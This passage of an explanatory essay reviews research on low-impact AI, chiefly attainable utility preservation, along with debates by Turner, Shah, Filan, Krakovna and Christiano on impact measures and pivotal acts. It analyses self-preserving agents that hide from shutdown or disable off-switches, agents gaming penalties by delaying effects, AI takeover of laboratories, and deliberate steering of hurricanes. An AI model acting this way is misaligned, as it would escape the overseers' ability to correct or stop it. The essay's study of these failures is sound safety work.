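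| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test a drug on a sliver of the tumour | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Use up the whole tumour | 1.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Take over the other laboratories | 1.5 | 30 | 30 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Without a penalty, the AI would take over the laboratories. With attainable utility preservation (AUP), it tests the drug on a sliver of the tumour. A version of AUP that penalises only losses in the AI's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals would stop it from using up the tumour but would still let it take over, because a takeover makes both auxiliary goals easier to achieve.

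At every step, AUP makes a fresh comparison between acting and doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the reason with a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the vase is broken there, so the robot is penalized for as long as the real vase survives. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. AUP penalizes the rescue only once, which removes the reason to undo it.

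An agent may be able to get around AUP's penalty. Turner proved that any action that changes how well an agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve some other goal. If the auxiliary set contained every computable goal, no useful action could avoid the penalty altogether. But the change may be tiny, and a small auxiliary set may miss it. Turner also lists ways of gaming the penalty, such as delaying an effect until after the period it covers.

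Delay matters for the replicator because Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996 per step, so a reward counts for 0.4% less with each step of waiting. If a step is one day, events ten years away count for less than a millionth of their full value, so the destruction of all life then would barely affect the Q-values. A longer step or a factor closer to 1 would help, but the AI would then need reliable forecasts over decades.

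### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable, even though people would be glad if it could do more of what they want, because an agent can gain capability by avoiding shutdown. If an agent expects its designers to switch it off unless it hides somewhere in the factory, hiding raises all its Q-values compared with doing nothing, since it can't achieve any auxiliary goal once it is off. A penalty only on losses in Q-value would permit this. In tests, versions of AUP and relative reachability that penalised only losses disabled an off-switch.

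The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future. In the laboratory, the terminal was unlocked only for a moment. Had it stayed unlocked, the AI could have done nothing for one step and taken over at the next. Q-values are calculated as if the AI will behave in the best possible way after its first action, so waiting one step and taking over immediately would have had almost the same Q-value.

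Turner and colleagues work through an example in which an agent has a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling it immediately has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch one step later. The penalty is the difference, 1, but it should be 250, because an agent that really did nothing would be switched off. To fix this, they have the agent predict what happens if it acts once and then stays idle for several steps, and compare this with staying idle throughout.

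Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make it clearer why losses and gains need separate arguments. In their model the agent doesn't know its true goal at first, and at each step there is a probability p that a human reveals it. Until then, the best policy treats every state as if it paid

(1 − p) × (average reward there) + p × (average of the best total reward attainable from there)

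Both averages are taken over the goals the human might have in mind. An Uber driver without a passenger faces a similar problem, and does well to wait near many likely customers.

This is a good argument against losing abilities, but it gives no reason to avoid gaining them. In the model, an agent that can do more is always better placed when the goal arrives, but this assumes the human will be able to reveal it. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent that maximised its own power might prevent people from correcting it. The case for penalising gains depends on this risk.

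Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains in what an AI can do can get in the way of desirable change. An AI would be penalised for inventing a widely useful algorithm, building a versatile factory or restoring electricity after a blackout, if it could use the results itself. It could keep the penalty low by leaving the results to others. A limit on power should allow an AI to design a cancer drug and hand over the recipe, even if the drug saves millions of people, because the AI can do about as much afterwards as it could before.

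Deflecting an asteroid is harder to allow under this restriction. Suppose each of the AI's two auxiliary Q-values is 10 if the Earth survives and 1 if it doesn't, because the AI would be destroyed too. Under the longer comparison, saving the Earth raises the sum of the Q-values from 2 to 20, so R is 18/2 = 9, compared with only 2 for the laboratory takeover. R is the same if people fire the laser and the AI only supplies the coordinates, because the AI survives either way.

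The designers could plan to switch the AI off permanently before the asteroid arrives, so that the collision no longer affects its Q-values. But the penalty would then not cover any harm after the switch-off, just as Alice's penalty did not cover any harm after the expected collision.

### Do theorems show that AIs will seek power?

Turner and four colleagues published theorems in 2021 that seem to support the conjecture. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average, over many possible goals, of the best total reward an agent could get from that state. They then prove that for most goals, in a precise sense, keeping options open is better.

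The proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states in every possible order, shutting down is best in 6 of the 24 orders and staying on is best in 18.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that theorems about power-seeking fall well short of showing that AIs will disempower humanity. An agent need not pursue something useful by every available means: Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Establishing a danger requires showing that a wide range of AIs would seek power to a catastrophic degree. The theorems show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly if the AI already has a dangerous goal. An agent can also seek power,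 as Turner and colleagues define it, to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Thorstad also questions the counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three outside, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in three quarters of the possible reward orderings. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there and stay, which would be an easy way to make them safe. If that seems implausible because a clever agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

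The last objection concerns how agents come to have their goals. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could, in theory, have had the opposite preference, but that doesn't mean this was ever likely. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AIs. At most, they show that designers need to use some judgement.

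AUP could survive much of this criticism. Thorstad denies that the arguments show that many AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The case for AUP depends on a different claim, that the AIs that would cause a catastrophe would mostly do so by gaining power. If such AIs are rare, AUP still protects against them, but preventing useful work becomes harder to justify.

Dreamland is more of a problem for AUP itself. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary goal. The best reward within reach then averages 0.5 if the agent can reach one state and 0.9 if it can reach nine, so entering Dreamland would look like a large gain in power. Designers could choose auxiliary goals more closely related to real tasks and resources, but they would need to know which ones matter.

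Thorstad is also less worried than Turner about badly specified goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that modern systems understand more than the literal instruction, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an AI would act during a long task with real tools.

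### Catastrophes without a gain in power

An AI can also do great harm without becoming more powerful. Suppose it recommends the replicator without realizing that the microbe will attack healthy tissue. AUP penalizes the recommendation only slightly, because the AI gains nothing and foresees no harm. Any measure based on the AI's own predictions would also miss this harm.

One can reply that a limit on power is meant to prevent disasters an AI would cause deliberately, and that designers can address mistakes by testing the AI and checking its advice. This division is reasonable, but it means that AUP does not block every catastrophe. Mistakes may also become more dangerous as people rely on AI for larger decisions.

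Even a foreseen catastrophe can escape the penalty if it doesn't change what the AI can do. AUP measures what the AI can do as a stand-in for what people can do. Turner imagines an event so traumatic that people can no longer get what they want, while every other kind of agent is unaffected. Turner uses the case to argue that human psychology, rather than human values, is fragile. The case also shows how the stand-in can fail, since an AI could cause such an event and its own Q-values might all stay the same.

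Most disasters would probably reduce an AI's power along with people's. A war or a collapse of the electricity supply, for example, would make most goals harder for both to achieve. But an AI with its own generators and a secure building would be less affected, and a careful designer might provide both.

### From a formula to a motive

Even if the formula were right, designers would still have to build an AI that acts on it, and Turner and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that nobody knows how to do this reliably. They describe their mathematics as a very small contribution towards low-impact AI, and think most of the work is in understanding how trained systems generalise.

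Turner had also come to think it misleading to treat a reward as the goal of a trained agent. In much of modern machine learning, a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. If designers subtract μR during training, the AI may learn to care about keeping its power small. Or it may instead learn to leave vases alone in rooms like those used in training, and behave quite differently when given access to a bank.

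Designers can avoid part of this difficulty by applying the penalty when the agent chooses an action. Overman and Bayati do this in their extension of AUP, which allows other kinds of scores in place of Q-values and adjusts μ as the agent works. The restriction then doesn't depend on the goals the underlying model has learned. But the scores still have to be accurate, and someone has to make sure that every action goes through the code that applies them.

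### AUP as one rule among several

AUP doesn't have to carry the whole burden of safety. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of it the fourth of five objectives. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In order of priority, Nayebi's agent should

1. defer to its human overseer,
2. keep its off-switch working,
3. tell the truth,
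4. avoid irreversible impact, and
5. do its task.

Nayebi adds up the five scores but sets their weights far enough apart that no task reward can make up for an irreversible first move, so the impact penalty works like a hard limit.

The agent may be unsure what state the world is in, so its impact score depends on its beliefs. In the simplest version, the designers choose several quantities between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works. The score is the average change in what the agent expects these quantities to be.

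Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act immediately and bypass the off-switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off. Nayebi proves that an assistant with the five objectives always waits. But an assistant can be corrigible without producing a net benefit, and vice versa. A perfectly obedient assistant does harm if its overseer approves a harmful plan. An assistant that disables its off-switch and then distributes a working cure does good, but nobody could have stopped it if it had been distributing a replicator instead.

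Nayebi proves that the expected benefit is at least zero under two further assumptions. The first is that the human switches the assistant off whenever the available information makes the action look worse, on average, than shutdown. The second is that shutdown itself has an expected value of at least zero.

However, the human's information may be poor, because the truthfulness score requires everything the assistant says to be true but doesn't require the assistant to mention everything that matters, such as what a microbe will do in ten years. An expected benefit of at least zero is also a low bar for usefulness, since an overseer who always switched the assistant off would meet both assumptions.

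## The case that no value-neutral limit is both safe and useful

Armstrong and Turner both hoped to limit an AI without first working out what people care about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated AUP with Turner online in 2018, thought this probably couldn't work. Shah wanted an impact measure to have three properties:

- objectivity, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan
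- usefulness, meaning that the AI can still do useful things

Shah believed that no measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. He had some intuitions behind this belief, but said he had not proved it or given an argument strong enough to convince everyone. In March 2019 he wrote, more cautiously, that the three were hard to achieve together. He thought researchers were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety, and would have to face the loss of usefulness at some point.

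The safety standard is strict because Shah had a superintelligent AI in mind. If its goal is wrong, it will search for the plan that best achieves that goal among those the measure permits, and will probably find any catastrophe the designers missed. The usefulness standard is low because the AI only has to do most of what people already used AI for in 2018. In terms of the separation condition, Shah expects that for any value-neutral R, some catastrophe will score no higher on R than a good deal of this ordinary work.

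### Getting two out of three

Shah gave a simple example of a measure that is value-neutral and safe but useless. Suppose an agent's task score never exceeds 1, and doing nothing scores 0. The measure subtracts 2 for any action other than doing nothing. Acting then scores at most −1 after the penalty, so the agent does nothing.

Shah was criticizing a list Turner had published of properties that a good impact measure should have. This useless penalty has nearly all of them. Turner pointed to the requirement that a measure be a "natural kind", a concept that picks out something real instead of an arbitrary rule. Shah answered that "anything other than inaction has an impact" seems natural enough. The penalty is clearly bad, even if people disagree about whether it is natural.

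Even a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing is safe only where doing nothing is safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it stops acting.

A measure that sets the penalty to zero for everything is neutral and useful but unsafe, because the agent can release the replicator as well as deliver the worldwide cancer cure.

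A limit can be safe and useful if it is not value-neutral. Suppose R measures the harm a plan does by the standards of the people it affects. The replicator then gets an enormous score, and the cure gets a score near zero. But nobody knows how to specify this R, and anyone who did could simply give the AI human values as its goal.

Lindner and colleagues describe a more realistic measure that fails because it lacks information about values. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different waste products, with a penalty that depends on the mass of waste. To use invented numbers, suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, another releases 50 tonnes of oxygen, and both make the same amount of product, worth a task score of 1. With a penalty of μ per tonne, the toxic reaction totals 1 − 10μ, the clean one totals 1 − 50μ, and a closed plant totals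 0. The AI picks the toxic reaction if μ is below 0.1 and closes the plant if μ is above 0.1, so it never picks the clean reaction.

Mass is a crude measure, and counting dead fish downstream would work better here. But whoever chose to count fish would do so because people mind when fish die, even if it isn't obvious that the counting itself requires a theory of human values.

### A world that prized Go

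In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Shah imagines a world in which people valued human superiority at Go so highly that AlphaGo's win would have been a catastrophe. The physical events are the same in both worlds, so a value-neutral measure gives AlphaGo the same score in each. A limit based on that measure must therefore either permit a catastrophe in the imagined world or forbid a harmless program in ours.

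Turner replied that an AI can win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for example by switching it off. One defeat would be a catastrophe only if people had a goal that a single past event could permanently ruin, and Turner doubted that people have such goals. Real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, and people can recover from lesser harms. Shah agreed that the example was extreme and that people probably don't have goals of this kind.

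Another commenter suggested that people might value never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner accepted that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, but regarded this as a separate problem.

The Go example shows that no measure can be both safe and useful for every set of values anyone could hold. Shah needs a stronger result, because designers only want a measure that suits the values people actually have. A fuse that cuts off any current above 13 amps prevents fires even though nothing in its design refers to houses or fires, because the dangerous currents in ordinary wiring are the large ones. Turner is betting that catastrophes have a similar sign, a change in power. But the engineers who chose 13 amps knew a lot about houses, and designers would need to know a fair amount about human values to check whether Turner is right.

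### Tasks people actually want done

Shah's other examples, such as designing a robot to care for elderly people, are closer to real work. Shah claimed, "weakly", that an AUP agent either could not do this at low impact or would also carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. AUP penalizes every action by an amount that is hard to predict, and a good design for a care robot might help people build a dangerous AI later.

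Another example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds in space. Shah thought an AI under AUP couldn't build such probes for people who wanted them but couldn't build them alone. Turner thought it could, by a method not yet published. Shah suggested one way might be to build a narrow AI that makes the probes and places them outside its own control.

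The probes seem harder for a neutral measure to handle than the robot. Like the cancer replicator, they copy themselves and spread as far as they can, and much of the difference is that people want the probes.

The last example is an asteroid about to destroy humanity. Shah said AUP would not let the AI stop it, even if the AI knew that people wanted it stopped. This fits the formula, since stopping the asteroid would also save the AI and so greatly change what it can achieve.

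Turner answered that AUP does take some account of what people want. If an action would make people switch the AI off, it reduces the AI's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, so the penalty goes up. An AI under AUP therefore has a reason to avoid anything its operators would hate. Shah liked this feature but did not think it solved the problem, because it raises the penalty for unwanted actions without lowering the penalty for a rescue that people want. And if this feature were the main thing keeping the AI safe, Shah would call AUP a way of teaching the AI human values rather than an impact measure.

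Turner replied, correctly, that the designers don't have to supply any information about values. AUP remains value-neutral by definition, because the AI predicts human reactions as it predicts anything else. But the protection then depends on people noticing what the AI is doing while they can still switch it off. An AI that expected them to notice too late would incur no extra penalty.

### Every action changes who is born

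Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, observed that any important computation ends up changing who is born. One cause is the computer's heat, which moves air molecules, creating small differences that grow until the weather is different. The computation also shifts people's timing, perhaps by making them wait for a program to finish or by altering the flow of traffic.

A measure that counted every molecule would therefore give the small trial an enormous score, and would hardly register that the replicator is worse.

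Designers must therefore choose which features of the world to count. Filan suspected that their choice would have to be very close to the one people make when they judge how good a world is. That choice would require human input, perhaps as much as teaching the AI human values would, and designers who had taught it those values would not need the impact measure. Filan called this more an impression than a belief, and he could not convince himself that no good method exists.

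The "Chaotic Weather" example in Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) shows how hard it is to choose what to measure. An AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or start an ice age, which cools the building more efficiently. Normal cooling and an ice age rearrange the air molecules by the same amount, so a measure based on molecules gives them the same score. A measure based on the average temperature of each region would distinguish them, and choosing it doesn't seem to require much knowledge of human values.

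In "Chaotic Hurricanes", normal cooling changes where hurricanes occur, but they hit empty land of little economic value. The AI could instead send hurricanes at industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data centre easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays the same, so counting them doesn't reveal the attack. Recording each hurricane's path does, but normal cooling changes the paths too. It seems the designers have to tell the AI that cities matter more than empty land.

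### Counting only what the AI foresees

On AXRP in 2021, Filan asked what distinguishes a butterfly that changes next year's weather from someone who deliberately sends a hurricane at a major city, other than that people care more about the hurricane. One possible answer is foresight, which was also Christiano's answer to the story of the sneeze and the hurricane. A measure based on the AI's own predictions, like Armstrong and Levinstein's, ignores hurricanes that normal cooling happens to move but counts one that the AI aims at a city. It gives the right result in both of Filan's cases without anyone having to specify that cities matter.

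Lindner and colleagues similarly recommended comparing probabilities, averaged over all the disturbances that the agent doesn't cause. Most methods instead compare two exact courses of events, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't, and in a chaotic world these soon differ in almost everything. Comparing probabilities should remove most of this noise. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned the idea into a working method.

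Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on relative reachability, thinks people already make allowances of this kind. We hold someone responsible for being hit by a car if they walked into a busy street, because the accident was easy to predict, but not for being hit by a brick that fell from a building. Likewise, nobody blames a commuter for the children who are born because she took a different route to work.

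Krakovna also saw the danger in giving an AI the same allowance. People can't use butterfly effects on purpose, but a sufficiently capable AI might. Exempting effects that pass through the weather would give such an AI a reason to act that way.

This loophole exists if the penalty relies on a weaker model of the world than the one the AI uses to plan. A penalty based on the AI's best predictions would cover the storm, because the AI has to predict where a storm will go in order to aim it. Krakovna considered using a weaker model for the penalty because it would ignore the butterfly effects that people ignore. The easiest solution she could see was to restrict the AI's ability to predict the effects of its actions, which would obviously make the AI less useful.

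Using the AI's best predictions also creates a problem because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the better an AI can predict the details, the more consequences count against it. An AI that could foresee which children would be born after each route to work would find that every route had a large impact. It would then do nothing unless the designers greatly lowered μ, which might leave the penalty too weak to stop real harm. Making the AI worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, because an AI that predicts badly causes accidents.

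A weather simulation gives some idea of how much difference deliberate use could make. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took five Atlantic hurricanes that had stayed away from the US east coast. For each one, an algorithm repeatedly made small adjustments to the weather two to four days earlier, to find a starting point that would bring a powerful storm to where Hurricane Sandy came ashore in 2012. It succeeded with all five, and every simulated storm was more intense than Sandy, with a lower central pressure. For one of the hurricanes, Fiona, Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of about the same average size, and none produced a similar storm.

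So a penalty on the predicted result would distinguish the destructive change from the harmless ones, but a penalty on the size of the initial disturbance would not. The simulation was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, though, and the changes were small only by the standards of weather, since they included shifting a trough in the jet stream. Hakim and Agrawal wanted to study rare storms and did not propose a way to steer real ones.

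### Turner's reply that impact isn't about the state of the world

Turner thinks Filan's problem comes from a mistaken idea of impact. Most researchers had measured impact by how different the world becomes, which forced them to decide which differences count. Turner proposes asking how big a deal an event is to someone, meaning how much it changes their ability to get what they want.

The size of an impact on someone doesn't depend on what they think the world is made of. A 20,000-dollar bonus matters as much to someone who has never heard of atoms as it does to a physicist. Turner also compares two events. In one, a distant shell of stars that nobody can ever reach rotates 180 degrees. In the other, the Earth is ruined except for what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum score, because no state with the stars in their old positions can be reached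 anymore. Almost anyone would say the ruin of the Earth matters more, because it takes away things people could have had.

These examples convincingly explain what people mean by impact, but they do so by referring to what the person wants. A bonus has a large impact on people who want things money can buy. Turner's theory of impact uses a person's true goals, while AUP uses auxiliary goals because nobody can write the true ones down, a gap Shah pointed out in 2019. Choosing the auxiliary goals then raises the same problem as choosing which features of the world to count.

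Krakovna thinks that random goals would be a poor choice for AUP. Most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so AUP's penalty would mostly protect the AI's ability to arrange air. Designers could give the AI senses too coarse to detect molecules, but then it might also miss poisonous gas in a room. Krakovna thinks this might mean that no measure can be both useful and value-neutral.

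Krakovna was more hopeful about chaos. In a chaotic world, neither acting nor doing nothing is reversible, so a measure that rewards returning to an earlier state cannot work. But breaking a vase makes it harder to have vases even if the weather changes unpredictably, so she expected that AUP could cope with butterfly effects if its auxiliary goals were well chosen.

Turner asked what would happen if AUP's only auxiliary goal were for the AI to stay switched on. Krakovna agreed that this goal has nothing to do with air molecules, and it contains no information about human values. Filan still thought that choosing auxiliary goals means choosing what to count, and that if this choice differed too much from what people care about, AUP would either forbid every realistic action or fail to penalize real harm. Turner asked for a central example of such a goal, and Filan didn't have one. Staying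 switched on may be an example, since AUP would penalize a catastrophe only if it changed the AI's chances of staying on.

### Who has to prove what

Turner also objected to how Shah argued. Turner wrote that people had yet to name a goal that AUP could not pursue at low impact, and had only shown that it rules out certain ways of pursuing certain goals. Likewise, Turner argued, anyone who thought a neutral measure would be unsafe should describe a terrible outcome with low impact by an objective measure. Turner had not yet seen such an example.

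Shah admitted that he couldn't give a concrete case in which AUP clearly fails, because reasoning about every possible goal of a superintelligent AI is too imprecise. But the lack of a counterexample didn't reassure him, because he had usually already looked for one without success. He wanted either an argument that covered all cases or a reason to think that no such argument was necessary.

Shah has the stronger argument on safety in this exchange. If the AI is much cleverer than the people checking the measure, their failure to find a loophole is weak evidence that the AI won't find one. Turner agreed that AUP was not yet safe enough for a very powerful AI, and claimed only that it had brought the goal much closer.

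Turner's challenge sets a low bar for usefulness. An AI that runs the small trial is working towards a cure for cancer at low impact, but most patients still die. A measure could allow some progress towards every goal yet forbid nearly all the large benefits. In a later comment, Turner accepted that low-impact AI can't do very ambitious things, at least for now and with some qualifications. By then Turner was more interested in using the research to explain why AIs might seek power.

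Turner's most general reply was that claims of impossibility deserve suspicion, because it is often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". Turner thought impact measures had been so difficult partly because researchers had wrongly believed claims like Shah's. Turner argued that one person working for two months had just solved several problems that used to look impossible, and had probably spent less than five minutes thinking about how to make AUP less strict. Turner compared Shah's attitude to that of someone who can't see how to build human-level AI today and concludes that it will take thousands of years.

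Shah responded by restating the claim as a test. Anyone proposing an impact measure should explain how it avoids the conflict between the three aims. Similarly, if someone thinks human-level AI is far off because machines can't form abstractions, anyone who plans to build it should explain how the machine will form them or why it doesn't have to. This test seems fair, and Turner's objection doesn't apply to it, because the test doesn't assume that the conflict is unavoidable.

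### Giving up neutrality

Krakovna accepts most of Shah's argument but thinks it matters less than it seems. On AXRP, she said that a measure which is both value-neutral and useful is probably impossible. She mentioned an example of Armstrong's, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it, in which a robot's shortest path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might mind a great deal if it is some special kind, and the robot can't tell which case it is in without information about what people want.

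However, she doesn't think an impact measure has to be neutral. Designers could use human preferences to decide which features of the world to count or how much weight to give each option. She wrote in 2019 that the important thing is for a measure to be easier to produce than a full account of human values.

It might well be easier, because a measure only has to reflect that people want to go on living to reject the replicator. It doesn't have to settle whether a cure is worth decades of extra pension payments. Krakovna also thought that keeping the measure separate from the rest of the AI's goal could make it easier for people to inspect, though she wasn't certain it would be easier to learn.

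Turner's reason for wanting neutrality still applies, since a measure that depends on human values could fail along with the attempt to teach the AI those values. The risk is smaller if the measure relies on only a few facts that people can check themselves, such as whether a plan leaves the air breathable. It grows with every exception designers add to allow a large benefit, because each exception requires a judgement about what people want. Researchers have not yet settled what the measure should contain. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, found many theoretical and practical difficulties in defining low impact and building an AI that has it.

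## The case that the work most needed is itself high-impact

Paul Christiano doubts that an impact measure would help much with the dangers he worries about most, even if researchers agreed on it and it matched people's sense of how much a plan changes the world in every case anyone could think of. Turner quoted Christiano's reasons in the 2019 question about pessimism.

Christiano wants AI systems that help people through a dangerous period. These systems would design and enforce agreements that limit risky technology, negotiate between rivals, forecast the effects of new inventions, improve institutions and help build safer AI. People would want this work to change the world a great deal.

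Christiano expects disaster to grow out of the same kind of work. AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, until people have little idea what is going on. They have to rely on AI to make any progress, so they give up choosing their direction. This might end in a sudden catastrophe, but he thinks the world is more likely to drift off course over months or years. No one stops for long because they don't believe everyone else will wait.

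Suppose two governments ask an AI to draft a treaty on inspecting data centres. One draft sets up inspections that officials can understand and change. The other leaves the inspections, and later the disputes about them, to AI systems whose decisions no official can understand. Both drafts bring new laws, agencies and budgets, and an accurate score for the amount of change might be 50 in both cases.

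Shah doubts that anyone can write down a neutral measure that is both safe and useful. Christiano's objection applies however well the measure is written. The separation condition requires the bad treaty to score higher than the good one, and it doesn't, even though both scores are accurate. Adding information about human values, as Krakovna suggests, would help only if R measured whether a change was good instead of how large it was.

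Turner's idea of power looks better suited to the problem, since people in Christiano's story lose the ability to choose. But AUP tracks what one AI can do. Drift consists of many small handovers. People make most of them willingly, and none has to give any single AI much power. Turner later conceded that it isn't clear how limiting any one agent's impact would prevent this.

Turner's partial answer was that events should move more slowly if each AI can push the world only a small way and no AI can suddenly become much more capable. Christiano had already described a situation in which that would be valuable, where people have the technology to transform the world quickly, have all decided not to, and mainly want to avoid doing it by accident. He thought this situation unlikely and unprecedented, though someone very pessimistic about other approaches might still see it as the best hope.

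### Pivotal acts

Arbital describes a different use for a low-impact AI. The AI would do one job, large enough to remove most of the danger from other AIs.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers mostly used it for an action that ensures a safe transition to AI far more capable than people, or makes one much more likely.

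The definition is deliberately strict. Arbital's list of things that don't qualify includes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well for people, and a black ace is one that doesn't. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but doesn't change the game much.

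In one of Arbital's examples, an AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each copy has about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but their chances are far better than if they had to race the rest of the world at ordinary speed.

An AI is easy to make safe if it doesn't have to perform a pivotal act. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. It is hard to find a pivotal act that an AI could perform without doing certain other things, where leaving those things out makes the AI much safer to build.

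Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that a safe but weak AI isn't enough, because restricting one company's AI doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. His usual example of an act large enough to prevent this is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only slightly overestimates the power needed. He also argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", one that would prevent such a catastrophe but that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform. People can't stop everyone else from building dangerous AI today, partly because the others don't want to be stopped, so they would need an AI that can do things people can't, and such an AI would not be safe merely by being weak.

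This is a good argument against relying on weak AI. It doesn't rule out a low-impact agent, which is supposed to be strong but hold back. However, the agent's restriction has to permit the high-impact act that is needed.

### Scoring a rescue

It is difficult to leave room for highly beneficial actions because preventing a catastrophe can change the future as much as causing one. Suppose Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure is applied to a single yes-or-no variable, whether anyone is alive in a hundred years. R is then the difference the AI makes to the probability of survival, so it can be large both for a pivotal act that raises that probability to 95% and for a catastrophe that lowers it to zero.

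| Chance of survival without the AI | R of the rescue | R of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.20 |

In the safest of these worlds, a budget of 0.5 allows the rescue and blocks the catastrophe. The two have equal impact scores when the chance of survival is 47.5%. Below that, as in the most dangerous world, the rescue scores higher, so any budget that allows it also allows the catastrophe. The measure therefore works worst in the worlds that most need a pivotal act.

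Adding variables might not help much, since most facts about the distant future depend on whether anyone survives. Counting only the next year's changes would lower the rescue's score but miss later harms. AUP has a similar problem, as the asteroid example showed.

Arbital describes three ways this could go wrong in practice:

- The rescue might push the penalty to its maximum. Nothing else the AI did could then raise the penalty, so the AI would have no reason to avoid other side effects.
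- The AI might carry out the act in whatever way was least likely to work.
- The AI might complete the act and then do something else to bring the risk back to its old level.

Designers could exempt the intended consequences from the penalty, but they would have to define which consequences those are.

One way to defend low-impact AI is to attribute any large effect to the people who use its work. Suppose an AI only runs experiments for alignment researchers, and at the end people can do about as much as they could before. If they later use the results to build a powerful AI, that seems to be their own doing. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but an impact measure that forecasts how people will use the results would still count the effect. A measure that ignores how people use the results would also miss any harm they do with them.

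### Safe enough for which jobs?

Wei Dai, who also answered Turner's question, pointed out that researchers mean different things by a safe AI. Some want an AI that is "safe for general use", while others want one that is safe enough to use for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Dai said that authors don't always make clear which they mean, and that this can confuse other researchers and policymakers.

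AUP, as Dai understood it, aims only to avoid catastrophic side effects. An AI whose only safeguard is AUP might still do serious harm on a smaller scale. Dai therefore thought nobody could safely use such an AI to invent a better widget or make someone more successful in life. People would have to use it only for work on existential risk, where lesser harms are worth risking.

Together, Dai's and Christiano's points imply that ordinary jobs don't justify the harm AUP might allow, and that any jobs that would justify it may need more impact than AUP permits. The best remaining uses for AUP are jobs that each lower the risk of catastrophe a little, such as finding security holes in important software.

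### Small jobs that add up

Christiano thinks many such jobs could be enough. In an exchange about Yudkowsky's views, he said he wanted AI to do many different things, including running factories, enforcing the law and making progress on alignment. He expected a good outcome to look "like humans but faster".

Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, agrees, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people and AI systems each make the world somewhat safer and no single contribution has to be dramatic. AI could prove that software is secure, watch for other AIs that have escaped human control, speed up vaccine development, or help design chips that let countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also argues for a process spread over many institutions, because a single lab planning to save the world alone would create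 more dangerous relations between labs and militaries. It acknowledges that a distributed process requires solving "a ton of coordination problems".

Other recent proposals resemble Christiano's original list. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends AI that helps people understand fast-moving events, and automated negotiation to help labs and nations cooperate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people should start building tools for collective decisions early, so that they are widely used by the time AI progress speeds up sharply.

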